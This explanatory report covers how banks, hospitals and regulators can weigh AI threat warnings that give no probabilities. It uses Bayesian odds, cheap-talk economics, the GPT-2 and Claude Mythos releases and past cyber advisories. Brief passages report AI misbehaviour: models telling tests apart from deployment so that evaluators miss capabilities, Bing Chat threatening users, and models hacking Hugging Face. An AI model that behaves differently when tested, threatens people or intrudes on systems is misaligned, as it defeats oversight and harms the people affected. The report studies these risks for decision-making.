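# When Institutions Should Act on AI Threat Warnings That Lack Quantified Evidence

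## What an unquantified warning is and what an institution must decide

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) advised operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. It did so because AI companies had found weaknesses in some current encryption. The details of those weaknesses remain secret. Banks, hospitals, regulators and governments receive similar warnings about AI, and they often have to respond before anyone can tell them how likely the harm is.

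An unquantified warning gives no usable figure for the probability, timing, severity or reach of the harm. It may still be correct. The people who issue it may have strong evidence they cannot publish, or the threat may be so new that nobody has any figures.

### Three claims inside a warning

A warning that AI has become dangerous usually combines three claims: that a model has a certain capability, that someone will use it to do harm, and that the harm will affect the institution reading the warning. Most available evidence concerns capability, because developers and government institutes can test a model in a laboratory. Whether someone will use the capability to do harm depends on attackers' goals and resources, and whether that harm will affect the institution depends on its own systems, staff and defences.

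*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, shows the difference between evidence of capability and evidence of use. It describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, which is evidence of capability. It also reports that criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively use general-purpose AI in their operations. It leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more, and a particular hospital could not tell from either finding whether its patient records are at risk.

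There is less evidence of use for manipulation. In experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content, but Bengio and colleagues describe real-world use as documented but not yet widespread. For biological weapons, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. It is still hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining and handling materials holds novices back. All this evidence dates from before December 2025. Models have become more capable since, which strengthens the first claim in each case, but the other two must still be settled separately.

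The probability that an institution suffers the harm is the product of three probabilities: that the capability is real, that someone uses it harmfully if it is real, and that the harm reaches this institution if someone does. If a bank puts these at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 (invented figures), the product is 0.005, or 1 in 200. A convincing demonstration of the capability raises the first probability to 1 and the product to 1 in 100. Further proof of the capability raises the product only if it also changes the bank's estimates of the other two probabilities, for instance by showing that the attack is cheap and needs no skill.

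A regulator would get a higher probability of harm from the same figures. If it supervises 1,000 banks and each has a 5% chance of harm once attackers use the capability, it should expect about 50 of them to be harmed. Harm to at least one bank is then close to certain, so the overall probability of that is about 0.5 times 0.2, or 0.1, twenty times the single bank's 0.005.

Some AI threats are malfunctions rather than attacks, such as a clinical system inventing a drug dose. The middle claim is then that the system will fail in this way in ordinary use. Here too, performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap." A model may do well on a benchmark but badly at a job. Some models also now distinguish tests from real deployment, so testers may overlook a dangerous capability.

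*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, uses the example of a knife to show that safety depends on context. Whether a knife is safe in general is a different question from whether it is safe on a playground. Similarly, a bank that reads about a new AI capability has learned something about the technology, but it still has to find out what that capability means for its own circumstances. The bank is usually better placed to do that than whoever issued the warning.

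### The four missing numbers

A warning may lack any of four numbers, and each gap causes a different difficulty.

- Probability is the chance that the harm occurs within a stated period. Without the period the figure means little, since a 10% chance over one year and a 10% chance over thirty years call for different budgets.
- Timing is when the harm could begin. An institution compares it with the time its own defences take to build. A threat five years away is urgent for a hospital that needs six years to replace its equipment.
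- Severity is how much damage an affected institution would suffer, in money, lost service or lives.
- Reach is how many institutions or people the harm would affect, and which ones.

Established harms can lack some of these numbers too. AI-assisted scams and fraud are well documented, yet Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain limited. A bank in that position knows the threat is real but cannot say how much to spend on it. Experts have also disagreed about the timing of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found that some experts thought such risks were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could arise within months.

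A warning can also contain many figures and still be unquantified in the sense used here. The 77% from the software competition is a precise measurement, but it is not an estimate of an attack's probability, date, cost or number of victims. A reader who treats a test score as the chance of harm has skipped two of the three claims.

### Hits, misses and the four responses

Whatever the warning leaves out, the institution will either act or not, and the threat will either arrive or not. That gives four outcomes.

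| | The threat is real and arrives | The threat is not real, or does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **The institution acts** | Hit: it pays for the measures and avoids some or all of the harm | False alarm: it pays for measures that this threat did not require |
| **The institution does not act** | Miss: it suffers the full harm | Correct inaction: it pays nothing and loses nothing |

At the time of the decision, nobody knows which column applies. An institution that acts more readily will turn some misses into hits, but also some correct inactions into false alarms. Only better evidence about which warnings are real reduces both kinds of error. The two errors also rarely do equal harm. A false alarm might mean a weekend of overtime for a hospital, while a miss might leave it without patient records for weeks. When a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, acting can be sensible even if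 the threat will probably never come. The threshold probability is the probability of the threat above which acting does less harm, on average, than not acting.

An institution can act on a warning in several ways. Suppose a hospital hears that a new AI model can find flaws in the software of its infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' bloodstreams.

The hospital can ignore the warning, which requires nothing now but leaves it fully exposed. Or it can watch, by assigning a named employee to follow the matter and writing down in advance what would change its mind, such as a confirmed attack on the same pumps elsewhere. Watching requires little, but it protects the hospital only if the signal comes early enough for staff to respond.

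The hospital can also work on fundamentals, meaning general security measures such as inventories, patching, backups and access control. These help against many threats, including attackers who don't use AI, so the money is seldom wasted if the warning proves false. Or it can take a targeted countermeasure, such as replacing every pump of the affected model. This helps only if the threat takes the form the warning describes. It may offer the best protection against that attack, but it is also the response the hospital will most regret after a false alarm.

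The responses combine. A hospital can repair its backups this month, watch for attacks on pumps, and put off the decision to replace them.

### The evidence dilemma

Postponing the burdensome part of a response seems prudent only if evidence will arrive before the harm does, and with AI it may not. AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for policymakers the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act too early, they may introduce measures that are ineffective or even harmful, and may be stuck with them. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be exposed to serious harm in the meantime.

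The first edition, from January 2025, described the dilemma a little differently, in a passage that Bommasani and colleagues quote. Early measures might turn out "ineffective or unnecessary", and waiting might make mitigation impossible if capabilities advanced suddenly. "Unnecessary" corresponds to a false alarm, and harm that comes during the wait is a miss. "Ineffective" has no cell of its own in the table. In that case, an institution believed a true warning and acted on it, but suffered the harm anyway because it chose the wrong measure. That risk is highest when a warning gives few details, because the institution must partly guess what to defend against.

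The dilemma is also harder for some threats than for others. Bengio and colleagues report that there is now robust empirical evidence of harms from AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, while the case for other risks is based on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. They make no policy recommendations, so they do not specify how much evidence should be enough.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

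Researchers have argued about that standard since at least 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed that many of those calling for "evidence-based policy" criticized the bill and doubted that AI could pose catastrophic risks.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), written by seventeen academics, makes the most careful version of the call for evidence. It argues that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard, because major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. It asks researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what existing tools such as search engines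 already make possible. It also proposes a blueprint that would match possible future conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate responses. The blueprint is useful to anyone who has a warning but no probability, because people who disagree about how likely an event is could still agree on what to do if it happens.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. A record without accidents is weak evidence about the risk of an unprecedented disaster; the space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine times before the launch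 that destroyed it.

Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel interests delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. To show the resemblance to the debate over AI, they print a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress on SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for proof, but not that the demand is mistaken in a given case, since some feared harms really are too poorly understood to justify an expensive rule. Bommasani and colleagues, who draw on the same tobacco and oil cases in the California report, say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

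Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on certain uses, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for process rules, including registration of the most capable models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

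One objection to these duties is that they would burden developers. Casper and his co-authors reply that leading companies have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. Another objection is that the duties would lead to heavier regulation. They reply that any later rules would follow because the new information had persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. The second reply is convincing. The first depends on the size of the burden, which they judge to be small compared with the possible harms, without measuring what compliance would cost.

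The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. The 2024 statement reserved its high standard for highly committal policy. It also favoured adverse event reporting and suggested that a registry of capable models might help. Casper and his co-authors criticised it mainly for being vague about what regulators should do. The California report then recommended whistleblower protections, third-party evaluation and adverse event reporting. It counted modelling and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm, since people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon, for example, without watching one explode. In the Stanford HAI interview *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, Bommasani described using policy to speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it does not paralyse decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research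 Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

People still disagree about expensive rules that are hard to reverse, especially where the harm might arrive before the evidence. Both sides accept that the evidence required should rise with the cost and permanence of the measure. A hospital or a bank faces the same problem on a smaller scale and can apply the same principle. A vague but credible warning can justify monitoring and basic work that is already overdue, but replacing every infusion pump needs a much stronger case.

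An institution that receives an unquantified warning should first judge its source. It should then estimate a base rate from similar past warnings and work out how likely the threat must be to justify acting. If it can't defend any probability estimate, it needs a fallback way to decide. It should then choose between general and targeted measures, commit to them in stages, limit how much false alarms reduce trust in later warnings, and review the decision once the outcome is known.

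## Judging a warning whose evidence cannot be inspected

Often only the people who issue a warning have the evidence for it. A bank cannot check the secret encryption weaknesses behind the NSA's December 2026 advice. It can still ask how likely it would be to hear this warning if the threat were real, and how likely if it were not. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio.

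### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability that the threat is real before the warning, and the posterior is the probability after it. Suppose a source issues a warning like this one in 50% of cases where the threat is real and 10% of cases where it is not. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the warning multiplies the odds by 5. A bank with a prior of 1% goes from odds of 1/99 to 5/99, a posterior of 4.8%. A bank with a prior of 20% goes from odds of 0.25 to 1.25, a posterior of 55.6%.

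Both banks heard the same warning and trusted it equally, yet one now thinks the threat unlikely and the other thinks it more likely than not. A bank that can only put its prior somewhere between 1% and 20% ends up between 4.8% and 55.6%, so its range grows from 19 percentage points to about 51. In odds, the top of the range is about 25 times the bottom both before and after the warning. A warning therefore doesn't narrow the range unless the institution can put limits on its prior, for instance with a base rate from similar past cases.

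### What makes a warning informative

A track record helps only if it includes false warnings. If a source warned before every real attack but also in every quiet month, its warnings have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The record should also cover the same kind of claim as the new warning. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, and said that neither attack affected systems then in use. Open work of that kind, with its limits stated, is a reason to believe the company when it later reports a cryptographic weakness it can't publish, but a much weaker reason to believe its predictions of when criminals will exploit one.

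Specific claims usually deserve more weight than vague ones, because events can prove them wrong. In an open letter on cyber defence in August 2026, AI companies and other firms predicted that AI-assisted attacks would grow in number and complexity in the months ahead (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Almost any course of events would fit that prediction, so the signatories risked little by making it. But detail should add weight only when somebody can check it, since anyone can invent it.

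Some secret claims are easier to check than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, contrasts the two July attacks. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up. A machine-checked proof can help verify it, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem states the right thing. A source with a practical attack could demonstrate it without revealing the method by recovering a key that an outsider created. If the attack exists only as a mathematical argument, a reviewer has to read the argument.

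### Cheap talk and costly signals

A source's interests also affect how far its words can be trusted. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that "do not directly affect payoffs" (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017, *Strategic Information Transmission*), so a sender faces no direct penalty for lying. How much a listener can learn from such messages depends on how closely the two sides' interests match. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the extremes. If both sides want the same action in every situation, the sender can reveal everything and the listener can believe it. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the listener can learn nothing from the messages.

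*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender whose interests partly differ from the receiver's. The sender reports only which of several broad ranges the truth falls in, and the ranges get wider as their interests diverge.

Their standard example fits a warning well. The severity of a threat lies anywhere from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. A hospital wants its response to equal the severity, while the source always wants a response 0.1 higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wants. If the hospital believed exact figures, the source would add 0.1 to each, so the hospital can't take them at face value. The most informative stable arrangement has two messages, "low" for severities below 0.3 and "high" for those above. The hospital responds with the midpoint of the reported band, 0.15 or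 0.65. A source that sees a severity of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If the source wants a response 0.25 or more above the hospital's preferred one, even two bands become impossible and the hospital learns nothing.

A source that exaggerates somewhat can still be informative if the listener reads its warnings as broad categories. Its precise statements need other support.

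Outsiders who cannot inspect the evidence behind a warning can look for a costly signal, which is an action the source would be less willing to take if the warning were false. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption years earlier than planned. The expense is evidence only to the extent that they would not have accepted it anyway. A company that keeps a model off the market gives up revenue but also gets publicity, so outsiders will disagree about how costly that signal is.

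Lying can also have consequences for the liar. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and models in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie at the other. In those models, silence is suspicious because a party with good evidence would show it. Silence is less suspicious when a warning concerns security, since publishing the proof could help attackers. The suspicion returns if the source also refuses to show its evidence to a trusted reviewer in private.

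### Whether confirmations are independent

A confirmation adds to a warning only if it could have come out differently. Suppose an agency tells a foreign partner about a threat, and the partner repeats the news without checking. The partner would have done so whether the finding was right or wrong, so its statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. If the partner's own experts instead examine the evidence, and would endorse 95% of true findings but also 50% of false ones, their endorsement has a ratio of 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. A separate discovery by people who knew nothing of the original work could have a ratio of 5. These figures are invented to illustrate the difference.

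| Evidence | Combined ratio | Prior of 1% becomes | Prior of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning | 5 | 4.8% | 55.6% |
| One warning, repeated by a briefed partner | 5 | 4.8% | 55.6% |
| One warning, checked by a briefed partner | 9.5 | 8.8% | 70.4% |
| Two separate discoveries | 25 | 20.2% | 86.2% |

The encryption warning had confirmations of both kinds. The day after the NSA's announcement, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. That confirmation adds very little unless British cryptographers examined the mathematics themselves instead of relying on the American account. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then said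 that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models. Separate work by competitors is much stronger evidence that AI can now find such flaws. It would be stronger still if the companies had said whether they found the same ones.

Outside testers are less independent when the developer controls their access to a model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that auditors who share unflattering results could lose early access, and proposes a neutral board to decide who gets it. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, suggest that a US government office should receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass them to expert working groups for verification. They estimate that the office would initially cost $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports. A hospital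 that can't inspect classified evidence would benefit from knowing that such a group had inspected it.

### The GPT-2 release of 2019

An early case shows how hard it is to judge an AI warning even years afterwards. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained to predict the next word on eight million web pages. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs from a prompt. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full model because of concerns about malicious use and release a much smaller version. It warned that people could use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing, but gave no probability or date for any of these harms. It called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not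 sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work.

Many machine learning researchers were unimpressed by OpenAI's decision. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, called it a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, objected that it would hurt researchers with few resources and do little to stop malicious ones. Hugh Zhang argued at greater length in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that OpenAI had hand-picked its samples, that none was good enough for direct misuse, and that nobody could verify research they couldn't examine. He also thought that publicity protects people against deception, as it had with Photoshop. Zhang corrected his essay because he had linked to the wrong page of raw samples. The right ones were much closer in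 quality to the stories OpenAI had chosen.

*GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation about Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes largely positive reactions to the caution among people who worked on AI policy. They appreciated the attempt to set norms even if this particular model was not especially risky.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then several groups had reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, had planned to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to the company and others.

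When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported its own and its partners' findings. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had adapted GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged it could not be aware of all threats.

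*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how Max Weiss, a student, used the smallest GPT-2 model in late October 2019 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. His program submitted them to a federal website, where they made up 55.3% of all comments, and he then withdrew them. When he showed a selection to 108 people, they classified the fakes correctly 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. OpenAI's concern about fake text was sound, but holding back the larger versions of GPT-2 could not have prevented this use, because OpenAI had never withheld the smallest one.

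Five years later, Jack Clark, who had helped write the original announcement, reviewed it in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He concluded that all the listed misuses had happened, but mostly much later, with far better systems, and with less effect than he had expected. The most disruptive use had been low-grade content written for money, which the announcement did not mention. He thought forecasters like him had a poor record on timing, scale and severity. They had also imagined attackers as skilled as OpenAI, but misuse spread once simple interfaces let anyone use the models. He regretted that OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its list, and suspected that withholding the model had made others more eager to copy it.

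It remains unclear whether OpenAI was right to be cautious. The lack of visible misuse in 2019 could mean that the model was harmless, that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that nobody noticed the misuse. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. Even if the alarm was false, acting on it was not necessarily a mistake, and the nine-month delay reduced researchers' access somewhat but was easy to reverse. Critics have a better case when they question whether the delay could have worked at all, given how easily others could copy the model, because people could have assessed that at the time and some did.

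### The charge that AI companies warn in order to advertise

Some critics of the GPT-2 decision argued that OpenAI withheld the model for publicity, knowing that journalists would cover a dangerous AI more eagerly than an ordinary one (KDnuggets, *OpenAI's GPT-2*, 2019). Critics repeated the charge in 2026 when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos, a model it described as exceptionally good at finding software flaws, from general release. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, argued that the model was an incremental advance. He recommended that readers "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone can verify them independently, which in Bayesian terms means giving those claims a likelihood ratio close to 1.

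Newport cited tests in which small, cheap models had found one of the same flaws as Mythos. A reader objected that the testers had shown those models the faulty code, often with hints, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs. The testers had called their results an upper bound on what the small models would do unaided.

Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, thought the question was about 50/50 but gave several reasons to take Anthropic's claims seriously. Anthropic had published cryptographic hashes of flaws it had not yet disclosed. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that lets a company prove later that it had written the document by a certain date. If Anthropic could not eventually produce the flaws, everyone would know. The UK AI Security Institute's own analysis was more measured but broadly consistent with the company's claims. Firms and governments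 that had received more information were acting as if the claims were true, although Wiblin allowed that some might want to stay on good terms with Anthropic. He also withdrew his claim in an earlier video that the model could break into "almost any computer on Earth."

The hashes are the most persuasive of these replies, because they would embarrass a company that had bluffed. But they support only the claim that the flaws exist, and provide little evidence of how much damage attackers would do with the flaws.

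Commercial motives can also lead a company to overstate or understate a threat, because a frightening announcement can advertise a product but can also invite regulation and unsettle customers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to convince investors that their businesses are sound while assuring governments that their models are not unacceptably risky. An admission that plainly hurts the company making it deserves extra weight. For instance, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models from hacking the AI company Hugging Face.

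An advertising motive makes a company more likely to publish a warning when there is no threat, which lowers the likelihood ratio, but the warning may still be true. If a company would publish a given warning in 80% of cases where the threat is real and 40% where it is not, the ratio is 2, and a prior of 20% rises to 33.3%. Newport's near-total discounting of such warnings is right only if the company would have published the same warning whether or not the threat was real.

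### Asking experts for rough numbers

An institution that still lacks figures can use structured expert elicitation, which collects estimates from people who know the subject, tests how good they are at estimating, and combines the results. A facilitator first turns the warning into questions with definite answers, such as whether, before the end of 2027, an AI-assisted attack will close a hospital in the country for more than a day. Experts answer privately so that the most senior person does not sway the rest. In many versions, they then compare their reasons and revise their estimates.

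For quantities such as days of lost service, experts give a range. They might name a low value that they think the true number has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Unlike a single figure, a range shows how unsure they are.

In the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts also answer calibration questions, whose answers the facilitator knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. If an expert is well calibrated, about nine in ten of their 90% ranges should contain the true value. The method gives more weight to experts who pass this test with narrow ranges. Suppose three experts put the chance of an attack at 1%, 5% and 20%. The plain average is 8.7%. If their calibration answers earn them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weighted average is 4.1%.

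A facilitator can test whether the weights help by setting them from half of the calibration questions and scoring the weighted and plain averages on the other half. If the weighted average does no better, the plain one is the better choice because it is simpler and easier to defend. A hospital without time to write good calibration questions can also use a plain average, as long as it reports the spread of answers beside it.

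People who are well calibrated on familiar questions may still misjudge a technology that changes as fast as AI. OpenAI's staff built GPT-2, yet by Clark's account they misjudged when its misuses would arrive and how serious they would be. Estimates about AI should therefore have wide ranges.

Experts who have seen only the public warning can't replace the secret evidence, and agreement among ten of them should not be counted as ten separate confirmations. If their estimate already takes the warning into account, it is a posterior, and multiplying it by the warning's likelihood ratio would count the warning twice. The facilitator should ask what they would have believed without the warning.

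### Questions to put to the source

Even a source that must keep its evidence secret can usually answer some of these questions:

- What did you observe yourselves, and what are you inferring about attackers or about institutions like ours?
- Which of your earlier warnings came true, and which did not?
- Who else has checked the evidence? Did they find the problem on their own, or did you brief them?
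- Could those reviewers have published a result that you disliked?
- Can you demonstrate the capability on a test that we or a neutral party choose?
- What do you gain if we act on this, and what have you changed at your own expense?
- Which of our systems would be affected, and what is the earliest date you would defend?
- If you can't give a probability, is it nearer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000?
- What would make you withdraw the warning?

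## Estimating a base rate from past cyber advisories

A base rate, the share of similar past warnings that were followed by harm, gives an institution a starting point for its estimate. If nobody has published one, the institution can build a rough base rate by listing past warnings and counting how many were followed by harm. Cyber advisories from before the AI cases are useful for this because most gave no probability and enough time has passed to see what happened.

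### Six warnings and what followed

In early 1992 antivirus researchers determined that a virus called Michelangelo would destroy the data on infected computers on 6 March, the artist's birthday. They knew the date, but nobody had a reliable count of infected machines. According to a history of viruses hosted by Stanford University (2000), John McAfee, the founder of an antivirus company, predicted that the virus would affect between 50,000 and 5 million computers, and it affected about 20,000. Newspapers favoured the top of his range. American Journalism Review's *The Little Virus That Didn't* describes CNN waiting outside McAfee's offices that day for a disaster that didn't happen.

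The warning about Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself), also named a date. In March 2009 investigators analyzed a new version and found that from 1 April it would generate 50,000 internet addresses a day, any of which its author could use to send it instructions. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes how the Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies and researchers, set out to block those addresses with help from the registries that control them. On 1 April infected machines began using the new addresses, but Microsoft's *April 1 2009 and Conficker* (2009) reported no new attacks and told customers that the risk remained. According to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the group later said its biggest success was keeping the author from controlling the infected machines and its biggest failure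 was not cleaning them.

In March 2017 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows. That month and in April, the English health service's IT body sent critical alerts telling organisations to install patches. The health department had no formal way to check whether they had done so, according to Digital Health's *NHS could have fended off Wannacry disruption says NAO report* (2017). On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware, which locked files and demanded payment, exploited the flaw. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). In England it affected at least 81 of 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and 595 family doctors' practices. STV News' *Basic IT security 'could have prevented' NHS cyber attack* gives an estimate of almost 19,500 cancelled appointments. Five hospitals diverted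 ambulances. A researcher limited the damage by activating a kill switch that evening.

Two years later Microsoft warned of BlueKeep, another Windows flaw that a worm could exploit without any action by the user. The NSA took the unusual step of issuing its own advisory, *Patch Remote Desktop Services on Legacy Versions of Windows* (2019), which cited the damage that earlier worms had done. The agency thought it "likely only a matter of time" before attackers had working code, according to Redmondmag's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Advisory on 'BlueKeep' Windows RDS Flaw* (2019). Potentially millions of machines still lacked the patch. No worm on WannaCry's scale followed, although attackers used the flaw later that year to install cryptocurrency-mining software.

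Log4Shell, a flaw in a free software component called Log4j, became public in December 2021. Log4j was inside a vast number of programs, and organisations responded on a large scale. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours responding, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In July 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigates major incidents, reported that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted. The board knew of no "high impact" incidents caused by foreign states, CBS News reported. But it also found that "no authoritative source exists" for exploitation trends, as quoted in HSToday's *Cyber Safety Review Board Makes Security Hygiene, Software Ecosystem Recommendations After Log4j*. Many organisations didn't record such attacks.

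The vaguest of the six warnings was "Shields Up", which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in February 2022 as Russia threatened Ukraine. CISA (2022) told every organisation to prepare for disruptive attacks but said it knew of no "specific or credible" threat to the US homeland. It based the warning on Russia's attacks on Ukrainian networks and the possibility of retaliation for sanctions. In March, more than 13,000 people from industry joined a three-hour call about the danger, according to bdpatoday's *SHIELDS UP* (2022). No destructive Russian attack on US infrastructure of the kind they feared became public in the following months.

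### Sorting the outcomes

Counting these cases requires a judgement about why harm did or did not follow.

| Outcome | Best candidate | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm after inaction | WannaCry | Many organisations did install the patch, so the warning was not wholly ignored |
| Harm despite action | Log4Shell | Attackers exploited it less than experts predicted, and records are poor |
| Little harm after wide action | Conficker's 1 April date | The author may have planned nothing for that day |
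| Little harm in any case | Michelangelo | Some users probably removed the virus beforehand |
| Unclear | BlueKeep, Shields Up | Nobody knows what would have happened without the warning |

The estimate that Michelangelo had infected 5 million computers is much more likely to have been wrong than right. If it had been right, users would have had to clean 99.6% of those computers in a few weeks to bring the number down to 20,000.

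BlueKeep is harder to classify. Administrators may have patched enough machines to make a worm unattractive, or attackers may have struggled to write reliable code. After Shields Up, better defences may have stopped Russian attacks, or Russia may never have ordered them. When people heed a warning, their response can prevent the harm that would have shown the warning was needed, a difficulty known as the preparedness paradox. Log4Shell is somewhat ambiguous too, because the large response may have kept exploitation below predictions.

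### From six cases to a probability

WannaCry clearly caused mass harm. Log4Shell is a borderline case, but counting it gives two harmful outcomes in six, or 33%. A raw share is a poor estimate when there are so few cases. If none of the six had led to harm, for example, the share would be 0%, which would imply that the next warning could not lead to harm either.

The rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, avoids this by adding one imaginary case with harm and one without:

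estimated rate = (cases with harm + 1) / (all cases + 2) = (2 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 3/8, or 37.5%

The formula follows from Bayes' rule if every rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before anyone looked at the cases. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of harm in exactly two cases out of six is 15*r*²(1 − *r*)⁴, where 15 is the number of ways to choose the two cases. That chance is about 33% if *r* is one third, 10% if *r* is 10%, and 6% if *r* is 70%. Weighting every possible rate by this chance gives a distribution with an average of 3/8, and the middle 90% of it runs from about 13% to 66%. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.05,3,5) and BETA.INV(0.95,3,5) give the two ends of that range.

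The range accounts for the small number of cases but not for mistakes in classifying them. If Log4Shell doesn't count as mass harm, the estimate falls to 2/8, or 25%, with a range of 5% to 52%. The estimate could also be too low, possibly by a larger amount. A government deciding whether anyone should respond needs to know how often mass harm would follow if nobody did. If Conficker, BlueKeep, Log4Shell and Shields Up all concerned threats that would have caused mass harm without preparation, the count becomes five of six and the estimate 6/8, or 75%. That is an extreme assumption, but it can't be ruled out from these six cases.

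Every case in this sample began with a warning, so the 37.5% base rate already accounts for there being one. An institution should adjust that figure only for what makes the new warning stronger or weaker than a typical one in the sample. If a separate discovery by a competitor doubles the odds, they rise from 0.6 to 1.2, and the probability rises to about 55%.

The estimate is also the probability of mass harm somewhere, not of harm to a particular institution. WannaCry affected about 34% of English NHS trusts. If another attack reached the same share, an average trust's probability of harm would be 0.375 × 0.34, or about 13%. This is probably too high, because WannaCry was the worst of the six cases.

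### Famous cases and the choice of reference class

People remember a warning if a disaster followed it, or if it got television coverage and no disaster came, but they forget the routine advisories that administrators read, acted on or ignored without consequence. A list drawn from memory therefore can't be used to work out how often an ordinary warning comes true, and an estimate based on it is probably too high.

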